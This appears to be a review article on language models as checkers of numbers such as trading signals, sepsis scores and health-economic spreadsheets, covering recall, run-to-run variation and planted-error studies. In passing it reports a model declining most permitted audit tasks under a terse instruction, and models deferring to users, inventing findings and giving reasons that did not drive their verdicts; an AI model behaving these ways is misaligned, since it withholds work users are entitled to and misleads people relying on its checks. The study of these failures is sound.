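# Language models as checkers of quantitative results: missed errors, stated reasons and repeated runs

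## What it means to ask a language model to check a number

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Fund managers, hospitals and drug companies have begun to use these models to check numbers that other software produces: a trading signal, a patient's risk score, the probability that a borrower will default, a result in a spreadsheet. The model receives the number with some context and outputs a judgment of whether it is right, usually with reasons. Human reviewers and fixed tests written in code used to do this work. Human review is slow, and a fixed test covers only the faults its programmer thought of. A language model can process news stories, clinical notes and whole workbooks, and its output is prose that anyone can read, though that doesn't necessarily make it a reliable guide to whether the number is right.

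### The parts of the arrangement

*Be Water* (2026), a paper on trend-following in share trading, describes a tool that uses a language model to check a trading signal. For each share, the tool computes an indicator called MACD, which is the gap between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the price. When the gap rises above its own recent average, traders call it a golden cross and read it as the start of an upward trend. A confirmed cross triggers an alert, and the tool then sends the share's name and data to a language model with the instruction to act as a quantitative analyst. The model returns its step-by-step reasoning, which the tool splits off and delivers first, and a report on whether the MACD signal is valid, with prices at which to buy, cut losses and take profit. The paper credits the separate reasoning with "providing full transparency", which assumes that the text shows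 how the model reached its conclusion.

In this example, the MACD program is the source system, meaning the model, formula or program whose output needs checking. The golden cross is the quantitative signal, meaning a number, score, forecast or flag that someone may act on. The language model is the checker. Its verdict is its conclusion on one item, such as "valid" or "error", and its explanation is whatever it writes to support that verdict. A run is one invocation of the checker on an item, with no memory of earlier runs.

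"Valid" can mean that the program did its arithmetic correctly, that the prices going into it were right, or that the share will go up. Only the last can't be checked until later, and even a sound model will sometimes get it wrong. For example, about three of every hundred borrowers with a 3% default probability should default. The first two meanings are the useful ones for judging a checker, because the right answer already exists at the time of the check. Many systems now in use or on offer still require the broader judgement.

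Investment has the most varied examples. Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing*, start from a momentum rule, which buys shares that have recently risen. They tell ChatGPT that a share is about to enter the portfolio and ask whether recent news suggests its past returns will continue. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), the checker reviews backtests, which are simulations of a trading strategy on past prices. One of its tasks is to judge whether a strategy that never traded has a programming error or had good reason not to trade. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a British venture fund where a language model scores start-ups from their pitch decks and a second call to the same model reviews the scores.

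*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in two emergency departments in San Diego. A conventional model computes a risk score from vital signs and laboratory results. Only when the score falls in an uncertain middle band does a language model extract signs and symptoms from the clinical notes. Separate calculators then turn these into likelihoods for sepsis and for the conditions that resemble it. The language model gives no free-form opinion on the score.

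*CredWise* (2026) proposes a prototype for credit decisions that keeps the default probability, the explanation and the lender's written policy separate and leaves the decision to a person. Health economists build large spreadsheets to estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, from the drug company AstraZeneca, has the language model Claude check these spreadsheets using an eight-phase protocol based on two existing checklists.

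### How the checker produces its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the randomness matters. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

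$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example of a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

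The model's scores are the same in every row. At a temperature of 1, the system looks up the order in about 64 of 100 runs and does something else in the rest. A verdict varies between runs in the same way when the options are "valid" and "error" instead of customer-service actions.

Many current models write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces the trace token by token, like all its output, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A one-word difference early on can therefore change the rest of the trace and the verdict at its end. In a standard model the computation for a given input is fixed, and the variation usually enters when the software draws the tokens. Hydari and Iqbal warn against the common misreading that two different traces show the network exploring two lines of thought inside itself and choosing between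 them.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, which should make all runs identical, but often they still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 runs of one open model at temperature zero, each asked to say something about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

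Other people's traffic caused the differences between the texts. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied. When the company rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

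*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured small rounding differences across several models and types of hardware and found that they significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but have almost no effect near 0 or 1. If a checker gives "valid" a probability of 99%, rounding will hardly change that probability, but repeated runs can diverge at many points in a long reasoning trace before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in models that write such traces.

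The user may have no control over any of this. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. A checker with access to live data may also get different input on each run. In Tang and Carson's system, the search engines rotate and web pages change, so a second run on the same pitch deck can rely on different sources. Someone who controls the whole system can remove the variation by fixing the input, the hardware conditions and the starting point of the random number generator, but this only repeats one answer without showing the others the model might have given.

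### What a verdict is worth

Two rates describe how well a checker separates wrong signals from correct ones. Recall is the share of wrong signals that the checker reports as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct signals that it reports as wrong. To work out how likely a particular signal is to be wrong after a verdict, a user needs both rates and the base rate, which is the share of all signals that are wrong.

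Suppose a source system issues 1,000 signals, of which 50 (5%) are wrong and 950 are right. The table compares two checkers that both wrongly flag 10% of the right signals and differ only in recall.

| | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signals flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Right signals flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong signals approved | 10 | 40 |
| Right signals approved | 855 | 855 |
| Share of flagged signals that are wrong | 29.6% | 9.5% |
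| Share of approved signals that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.5% |

When the better checker flags a signal, the signal is wrong about 30% of the time, so most flags are false alarms. Its approval is useful because it cuts the chance of an error from 5% to about 1.2%. The weaker checker's approval lowers that chance only to about 4.5%. The weaker checker can still look good in use because more than 95% of the signals it approves are right, even though 95% of all signals were right before the check.

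In general, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, the chance that an approved signal is wrong is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

If recall equals the false alarm rate, this expression reduces to $b$, and approval provides no information about whether a number is correct. This happens when a checker flags a tenth of wrong numbers and a tenth of correct ones, however good its explanations are.

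The figures in the example are plausible. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues deliberately put errors into copies of a real spreadsheet and measured a recall of about 80% when each copy held a single error. In another test on health-economic models, *Off the Shelf LLM, Human Expert or Purpose Built Agent* (2026), 31% of what an ordinary language model flagged was a real error, compared with 85% for a purpose-built system. The base rate is harder to find, because outside such tests nobody knows how many of a source system's outputs are wrong.

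The same arithmetic has long been familiar in medicine. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined a sepsis warning score built into hospital record software, using data from 31,951 hospital stays. When each patient's highest value was used, the warning score ranked a stay with sepsis above a stay without it 86% of the time. But sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of stays, and only 14.5% of the alerts were correct.

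A second look can reduce false alarms. In the San Diego system, the share of correct alarms rose from 22.6% to 52.9% once the language model read the notes, while the share of sepsis cases caught fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, false alarms dropped from about 250 to about 64. Some of this gain may come from the combined system's different alarm thresholds rather than from the language model. The gain also depended on giving the model a narrow task. When Shashikumar and colleagues had it identify sepsis from the notes alone, it caught 34.4% of cases.

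### Three questions about one answer

Asking a language model to check a number raises three separate questions: whether the verdict is right, whether the stated reasons describe what produced it, and whether another run would return the same verdict. A user who reads "valid", followed by good reasons, and gets the same reply on a second attempt will tend to be reassured without separating the three questions.

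Suppose a company merges every ten of its shares into one, the price per share jumps tenfold overnight, and the data feed does not correct the older prices. The resulting golden cross is purely an artefact, so the right verdict is "error". One checker recomputes the averages from the prices in its prompt, confirms that the cross is there, and returns "valid" with that explanation on every run. Its verdict is stable and its explanation accurately describes what it did, but the verdict is wrong. A second checker returns "error" on every run and cites thin trading volume, but its verdict changes to "valid" when a remark about the data supplier having trouble that week is deleted from the prompt. Its verdict on the original prompt is right and repeatable, but its explanation leaves out the remark that led to it. A third checker sometimes works through the tenfold jump in its trace and returns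 "error" for that reason, and sometimes passes over the jump and returns "valid". Someone who sees one of the "error" runs gets the right verdict and an accurate explanation, but another run may return "valid".

Sound reasons do not settle the second question either. Thin volume may be a sound reason to distrust a golden cross and still have played no part in the verdict. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, scored the reasoning behind language models' share picks separately from the picks' returns, because a pick can make money by coincidence, but this tests only whether the reasoning is sound. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the reasons that language models give for their credit predictions as unverified, and compares them with a separate estimate of how much each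 input influenced the prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that fluency is a particular danger, because an ungrounded rationale for a credit score is more persuasive than the correct one.

Tang and Carson designed their venture fund's system to address all three problems. They write that language models tend to agree with the framing they are given, vary from run to run, and state reasons that need not reflect what drove the output. Their system therefore uses code for the arithmetic, lets the reviewing call lower a score by at most 20 points but never raise it, and records the sources and the scores before and after each step. On 142 investments at least three years old, the full system ranked a failed investment below a surviving one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for an unconstrained model. Most of that small gain came from the reviewing call, and some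 of the apparent skill may be hindsight, since the web searches could turn up what happened to the companies later. Tang and Carson did not measure how much the scores change between runs.

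## Which errors in quantitative work language models find and miss

A checker's recall is the share of errors it detects, so calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were. A checker detects an error when it reports the faulty item as wrong and identifies what is wrong with it, but researchers differ in how much identification they require. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks*, ask the model only whether one marked number in a passage is wrong. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, count a detection only if the model extracts the faulty sentence from a financial document and names the right type of error. The same output scores lower under a stricter rule, so percentages from different tests are only roughly comparable.

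### Why researchers plant errors

Real documents rarely come with a list of their errors. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes an audit of 28 recently updated cancer guidelines by a combination of Gemini and GPT models. Among other things, the models found errors in the formula for the Sokal score, which sorts patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia by risk. Such an error could cause a high-risk patient to be classified as low-risk and given a different first treatment. The find was useful, but it doesn't show the models' recall, because nobody knows how many other errors they missed.

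Counting the errors a model reports doesn't help separate sound articles from faulty ones either, if the model flags nearly all of them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models read the full text of journal articles and reported "clear errors" in most of them. One model, Gemma 3 27B, did so for almost every article. Some of the reported errors may be real.

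Planting errors solves this problem. A researcher changes something in material that appears to be correct, records the change and gives the altered version to the checker. The researcher also has to include unaltered copies, because a checker that called everything wrong would have a recall of 100% on the altered ones.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) pairs trading strategies with copies that contain a look-ahead error, meaning that they use information from after the trade. In one example, a DeepSeek model with an open-ended prompt correctly flagged the rigged copy and cited the line that used a future return. It also reported the same error in the clean version, citing legitimate lines of code. A test with only rigged copies would not have revealed this false alarm. The rate of false alarms depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

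For a test to be fair, a planted error must also be visible to the checker. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on company financial statements, excludes three planted errors from its scores because the altered figures did not appear in the text the models received.

### Seventy-two errors in a cancer cost model

For their spreadsheet test, presented in November 2026, Ribes and colleagues used a cost-effectiveness model of a cancer treatment. Such models use survival curves to estimate how many patients are stable, have worsened or have died at each point in time, then assign costs and quality of life to each group. The workbook had 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells.

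The researchers planted 72 errors in a workbook. Some broke its structure or syntax, and others replaced a formula with a typed-in number, pointed to the wrong cell or used faulty calculation logic. Others were mistakes in copying values, in units or in interpreting results. The rest broke rules that should hold for any inputs, such as the shares of patients in all states adding up to 100%. The researchers put each error into its own copy of the workbook and all 72 into one further copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every copy three times, with plain prompts and no special tools.

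| Planted errors found | One error per workbook | All 72 in one workbook |
|---|---|---|
| In at least two of three rounds (majority) | 58 (81%) | 33 (46%) |
| In at least one of three rounds (union) | 64 (89%) | 51 (71%) |

The researchers planted one error in each workbook, and a single round found between 56 and 60 of these errors. Combining the three rounds adds a few more, but someone then has to check every cell that any round flagged, and each review flagged a median of eight cells. The abstract doesn't classify the other flags, which could be real defects in the original model, cells affected by the planted error, or false alarms.

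Claude found nearly all the errors in calculation logic and syntax and nearly all the typed-in numbers. It did worst on copied values and units. In all 14 errors that it missed by majority, the altered cell held a valid formula that returned a believable number. Some values disagreed only with their source document, and some labels or units were wrong without affecting anything else. Other errors were in cells with no similar cells nearby for comparison, or in formulas that pointed to the wrong cell.

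Recall fell sharply when all the errors were in one workbook. The workbook was the same size in both conditions, so its length can't explain the fall. Recall probably fell because a review reports a limited number of findings and obvious errors draw attention away from subtle ones, although Ribes and colleagues did not test this. High recall on workbooks with one error may therefore overstate how well the same checker would do on a rough draft with dozens.

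In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typographical errors, reversed statements and absurd insertions in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. When they overloaded the model with a large batch of papers, it invented findings, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of them. In the crowded spreadsheet, the main failure was instead omission, and there were only seven false positives.

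The spreadsheet test is limited evidence. It was reported in a conference abstract whose authors work for Genesis Research, a research consultancy. The test covered one workbook and one language model, and the abstract does not report recall separately for each type of error.

### Internal and source-dependent errors

The pattern in the 14 misses reflects a more general distinction between internal and source-dependent errors. An internal error contradicts something else in the material the checker has, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. A source-dependent error contradicts only something outside that material. Suppose a contract sets a drug's monthly price at £2,400 and someone types £4,200 into the workbook. Every formula that uses the price still works, and the result looks reasonable. A checker that has only the workbook can't find the mistake, however carefully it reads, because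 the evidence is in the contract.

Sakamoto and colleagues illustrate the difference with Mozart's dates. "1756–1691" must be wrong, because the death year comes before the birth year. "1756–1801" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that Mozart died in 1791. That date is probably in a language model's training data, which can then serve as the outside source, but it can't do so for the price in a private contract or a result in an unpublished trial. Sakamoto and colleagues also changed numbers at random in ordinary passages and had a sample of the changes classified. Annotators judged about 30% undetectable even for people, because the changes were slight or required professional knowledge to notice.

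Many routine checks cover only internal errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which evaluates financial spreadsheets built by AI systems, requires that subtotals match their line items and totals, that no formula shows an error value, and that no warnings remain about numbers stored as text. A workbook with the wrong drug price could pass all these checks.

Supplying the source helps only if the checker confirms that each number belongs to the method, period and unit that the text gives for it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Such a number appears in an experiment's output, but the agent's paper attaches it to the wrong claim. A check that only searches the output for the number will find it and approve the claim.

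Recall therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. A checker that finds 95% of internal errors and 10% of source-dependent ones would have an overall recall of about 82% if 15% of the errors were source-dependent, and about 53% if half were. The 81% that Ribes and colleagues measured applies to the mix of errors they chose to plant.

Arithmetic errors may be a small share of the errors that occur in practice. *FinVerify* (2026) examined 190 wrong answers from financial agents (language models that look up data and calculate with it). Only 2 of the answers (1.1%) were wrong because of arithmetic, a sign or a basic accounting identity. Checking whether the figures add up would have missed almost all the rest. The proportion may differ in spreadsheets built by people, who make more mechanical errors. But as AI systems produce more of the numbers that need checking, a checker that is good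 at arithmetic will have fewer errors to find.

Ribes and colleagues expect that giving the model the source documents would narrow the gap, but they did not test it.

### Errors that checkers miss although the evidence is there

A checker may miss internal errors that it could in principle find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and left evidence against each one in the manuscript. In one example, the abstract claimed a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still reported 2.25. Two models found 12.1% of the errors when writing ordinary reviews, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures.

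Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large are well behind the best current models, so their low percentages are not an upper limit for language models. The effect of the instruction is more informative. A model asked for a review produces text that reads like one, which it can do without comparing any two numbers. Anyone who wants a number checked should therefore ask for that check specifically.

The models also seem to miss more errors when the conflicting pieces of evidence are farther apart. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another with a p-value of 0.08, where the contradiction is within one sentence. Neither Pixtral-Large nor Qwen found any of the errors that reversed a trend shown in a table or another passage. Qwen found at most 3% of the numbers that conflicted with a number elsewhere in the paper.

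*ProReviewer* (2026) tested more elaborate reviewing systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system found 27% of the errors. Many of the misses were numerical inconsistencies it overlooked. It recorded other errors in its working log but left them out of the final review.

Earlier tests found similar weaknesses in models that are now obsolete. GPT-4 and its contemporaries did worst, relative to people, on numbers that required calculation or expert knowledge, and Sakamoto and colleagues found that these models also rejected correct numbers more often than people did. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning across a financial document, but only 28% of the errors it reported in that category were real. Human readers found 44% of these errors, and about 85% of their reports were correct. Because people also miss many errors,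 language models should not be held to a standard of perfect recall.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is a harder test because the model must repair errors as well as find them. Its 100 debugging tasks use financial workbooks with an average of 21 sheets, and the instructions do not give the location or type of the errors. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, fully repaired 12 workbooks. On average, it corrected about half of the cells that needed changing.

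These figures measure correction, and only indirectly detection. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong sign, but only 18% when formulas displayed error values such as "#REF!". Error values are easy to see, but it is hard to trace them through several sheets to the broken reference that causes them. The analysis of the failures is also relevant to detection. Two of the most common causes were that the model inspected too little of the workbook and that it chose the wrong cells to change. However well a model reasons, it will not report an error in a sheet it never opens.

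A checker sometimes reads the faulty line and still approves it. *AQuA* (2026) describes a case from the development of a system for trading research. One language model wrote code for trading features, which are the inputs to a forecast, and another reviewed the code for look-ahead errors. The reviewer approved a feature that measured the volume traded so far that day as a share of daily volume. The feature's description suggested that it used only past data, which gave the reviewer a ready justification.

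The code divided the number of shares traded so far by the total volume for the current day, which nobody knows at 11 a.m. If two million shares have traded by then and the feature equals 20%, it reveals that the day's total will be ten million. A person found the error in a manual audit. The developers concluded that the model that reviews code can miss the same errors as the model that writes it.

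The reviewer could have exposed this error by computing the feature's value for 11 a.m., changing only the afternoon's trades, and computing that value again. If the feature used only past data, the value would not change.

### What running code adds to reading

A checker without a code tool has to do any calculation in the text it generates. It may make mistakes, and it can't realistically work through thousands of cases. With a code tool, it can write a short program, run it, and continue from the exact result. This lets it recompute a total or change one input while holding the others fixed.

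Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, measured how much difference this makes. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained small neural networks to predict death within a month. In some simulations they planted a relationship, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value passes 6. The task was to describe what each network computes, including any planted relationship. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights in its prompt and had no tools. In others, it could run code and either inspect the weights or only get predictions from the network.

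Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights and the default instruction, it recovered a simple threshold in all three runs but an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three. In the failed runs, it wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it approximated the network with a straight line around one typical patient, which was accurate only near that patient.

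With code, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. The ability to calculate mattered, but Astra did just as well when it could only request predictions as when it could also see the weights. This suggests that an outside auditor may not need a vendor's model file.

The same study included a network trained on biased data. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take patients home to die. With code, Astra identified this group in all six runs. Without code, it found the group in two of three runs and placed the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

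The result without code also depended on the instructions. Under a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the request did not define what the group's risk should be compared with. With a longer instruction to choose a sensible comparison and give a best estimate, it declined none, so a model can fail to report an error because of how the user set the task.

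Even a model that can run code needs outside information to find some errors. Astra could find the women farmers because their predicted risk differed from the pattern in other patients. If the records had missed the same share of deaths in every group, the women farmers would not have stood out, and only better records could have revealed the problem. Similarly, a program can confirm that a total follows from a drug price without showing that the price is right.

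### Planted flaws in models of stroke outcome

Simulated data is tidier than real data, in which natural irregularities can hide a planted error. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) therefore repeated the exercise with the International Stroke Trial, a public database of 19,435 patients. They trained models to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency, from 25 facts recorded when the patients entered the trial. They used four types of model for each outcome, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, bringing the total to 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

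The flaws changed the log-odds that the models produce. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In eight copies, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1 for a small group of patients, such as women with one severe type of stroke. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into about 27%. In another eight, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor so that, for example, drowsiness reduced the predicted risk. In the last eight, they added a sudden jump or drop of 1 in the log-odds at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

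GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones were flawed. Its only tool ran code and returned the model's predictions for any patients that Astra made up. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws but asked for problems of these three types. Astra also had to write a simpler formula, called a surrogate, that reproduced the model's predictions. Liu and Yang set the judging rules in advance and applied them with a program.

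On average, the surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds ($R^2 = 0.976$), compared with 95.9% for a formula fitted by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's formula, so they are hard for a person to understand.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three misses involved one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder on the risk of death, the smallest of the reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed about the planted flaw, so the 72 runs count as 24 independent tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

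Astra also reported 1,132 other problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the preset test, although they had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a problem had to appear in the model's average behaviour as an effect of at least 0.25 in the reported direction. Most of the reports that failed still described something real, often a smaller step or an effect that applied only to some patients. In a later analysis, Liu and Yang could not find 15% of the checkable problems in the models. They chose the categories for this analysis after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

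Astra's main practical weakness was reporting problems in clean models. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them, and these lists averaged 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 for the flawed models. Much of this came from two types of model whose predictions move in small steps by design. A user who took any reported problem as a sign of a faulty model would have rejected most of the clean ones. Listing the planted flaw first helps only a user who already knows that there is a flaw, since a list for a clean model also has a first item. Of the 21 first items on the clean models, 6 passed the preset check, and 11 described something that was not in the model.

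Liu and Yang also asked Astra for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 it found in the clean models, 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of factors. Querying a prediction model can show what it has learned, but data from patients are needed to tell whether that is true of patients or just noise.

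The authors state several other limits. They tested one language model on one dataset, which is public and much studied, so Astra may already have known some of its results. The planted flaws were artificial and mostly large. The prompt named the types of problem to look for, so the study doesn't show what Astra would find without that guidance.

### Checkers compared with purpose-written scripts

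Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional script to look for the same flaws. It searched for groups of patients with unusual predictions, checked the direction of ten established risk factors, and looked for large steps. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check.

| Task | With a language model | Script without one |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in stroke models (Liu and Yang) | 69 of 72 runs | 24 of 24 models |
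| Group with unrecorded deaths (Liu and Yang) | 6 of 6 runs, exact age boundary | One script found the group with a shifted boundary, another missed it |
| Errors in financial reports (*AUDITFLOW* (2026)) | 87.7% for the best system, 68.6% for a single agent | 86.7% |

The comparison on the stroke models favours the script. Its authors knew what types of flaw they had planted, gave it the list of risk factors, and built it around the same measures they used to judge the reports. Astra received neither a list nor a search procedure and worked out both itself. Even with its advantages, an early version of the script found none of the planted groups in a trial run, and its authors had to change its search method.

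*AUDITFLOW*, a system for checking structured financial reports, gives several language-model agents access to a rule-based checker. In its best configuration, the complete system was 87.7% accurate, one percentage point more than the checker alone. With three of the six underlying language models, it was less accurate than the checker. Someone who saw only the 87.7% figure would probably credit the language model with accuracy that came from the rules.

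Scripts like these existed before language models. *Beyond fabrication* describes a tool called statcheck, which recomputes p-values in psychology papers from the papers' other statistics. In a study of roughly 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Another test, GRIM, looks for averages that are impossible given the number of participants. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right.

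A script applies the same rules to every case, and its user knows exactly what it covers. It misses any error its author did not anticipate and can flag harmless irregularities. The rule-based verifier in *FinVerBench* catches every planted error that breaks one of its accounting rules, but it can't distinguish these errors from the noise in real company data.

A script is usually better when the possible error is known in advance. A language model is more useful when nobody has written a rule for the error yet, or when the rule is hard to put into code. Liu and Yang suggest combining the two, with the language model proposing problems and a program testing each one before a person sees it. This would have removed many of the reports about the clean stroke models, but it can't catch an error that the language model never proposed.

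After the look-ahead error, AQuA also stopped using the language model to write the code for trading features, and now restricts it to a fixed set of approved operations.

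## Explaining an error instead of reporting it

The reviewing model in AQuA approved a trading feature that used future data, and the feature's misleading description gave a reason to approve it. One case can't show whether the model overlooked the faulty line of code or was rationalising, meaning it would have defended the feature whatever the code did.

A checker rationalises when it gives a plausible justification for an output regardless of whether the output is right. Identifying this requires comparing its replies to right and wrong outputs, because a single rationalisation may be well argued and contain only true facts. An experimenter can test for it by giving the checker matched pairs, each with a right output and a copy containing an error, and counting how often it justifies each kind. If the checker justifies 90% of the right outputs and 88% of the wrong ones, its justifications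 hardly depend on whether the outputs are right. If it justifies 90% of the right outputs but only 15% of the wrong ones, its justifications clearly do depend on this, and the 15% are ordinary misses.

A simpler test is to give the checker a negative control, which is an input with nothing to explain, such as a trading alert computed from shuffled prices. If the checker explains why the alert makes sense, its explanation can't be based on a market trend, because shuffling destroys any trend.

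### Six ways to approve one wrong number

Suppose a lender's program gives a bakery a 2% probability of default. The loan file lists debts of £480,000, but someone typed £48,000 into the program. With the right debt, the program's formula gives 11%. The checker receives the file, the program's inputs and the formula, so the right verdict is "error". It might approve the 2% in any of these ways:

| Behaviour | How the checker comes to approve the 2% | Experiment that exposes it |
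|---|---|---|
| Oversight | It cites the bakery's steady profits and never compares the two debt figures | Ask it to copy out both figures first, and see whether the verdict changes to "error" |
| Rationalisation | It mentions both figures and suggests that the lower one leaves out secured loans | Present 2%, 11% and 40% for the same file in separate runs, and see whether it justifies all three |
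| Invented facts | It cites a guarantee from the owner's family that is not in the file | Look up every stated fact in the file |
| Deference to the user (sycophancy) | It agrees because the user wrote "I'm sure this is right" | Remove or reverse the user's opinion and keep everything else |
| Anchoring | Its own estimate comes out at 3% because the prompt contains the 2% | Ask for an estimate before showing the program's number |
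| Attachment to a prior belief | It treats bakeries as safe borrowers whatever the file contains | Change the type of business, which the formula ignores, and keep every figure |

Matched pairs alone don't distinguish rationalisation from oversight, because a checker that never compares the debts approves both the right copy and the wrong one. If the checker is also asked to copy out both figures, one that had overlooked the difference should report it, while one that rationalises explains it instead. The behaviours can also combine. A user's confidence may push the checker towards a verdict of "valid", and the checker may then invent a guarantee to justify it.

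### Patterns in random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, used random numbers as a negative control. The title refers to Francis Bacon's 1620 claim that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers showed five language models five terms from each of 724 number series and asked them to state the regularity in one sentence.

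Some of the series were regular. In an arithmetic series, each term is the previous term plus a fixed amount (8, 9, 10, 11, 12). In a geometric series, each term is the previous term multiplied by a fixed number. In a "difference" series, the gaps between terms grow steadily (4, 7, 11, 16, 22). Others were regular except for one term that was off by 1. A further hundred were random whole numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, and another hundred were random but increasing.

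OpenAI's o3, one of the five models, judged all 3,620 answers. An answer succeeded if it described the numbers correctly. "Random" also counted as a success for every series that was not fully regular. The researchers then repeated the test with an added sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to call a series random if it found no significant regularity.

| Type of series | Average success, original prompt | Average success, "random" allowed |
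|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Difference | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Regular with one wrong term | 34% to 42% | 45% to 54% |
| Random but increasing | 35.4% | 56.4% |
| Random | 26.8% | 78.0% |

With the original prompt, the models gave false patterns for most of the random series. Some of the patterns o3 and o4-mini proposed drew on atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players and telephone country codes, and did not fit the numbers. When o3 judged its own answers on the random series, it accepted only 52 of 100. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as wrong. However, the judging prompt included the rule that had generated each series, which o3 did not have when it wrote the answers.

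Much of the models' failure to recognize random series came from following an instruction with a false premise. The original prompt asked them to "explain the regularity", which presupposes that there is one. When an extra sentence allowed "random" as an answer, the share of random series that the models called random rose from 12.8% to 75.8%. If the models had been unable to tell random series from regular ones, they would also have started calling regular series random, but their success on regular series didn't fall. Most of the models could therefore make the distinction. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that the models are under an implicit compulsion to give an answer.

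A weaker version of the claim still holds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve when the prompt was changed: its success rate on random series was 31% before and 30% after. A model that reports no pattern only when the prompt allows that answer will also give a false pattern to any user whose prompt does not. Asking a checker to "explain why this alert makes sense" is another form of the original prompt.

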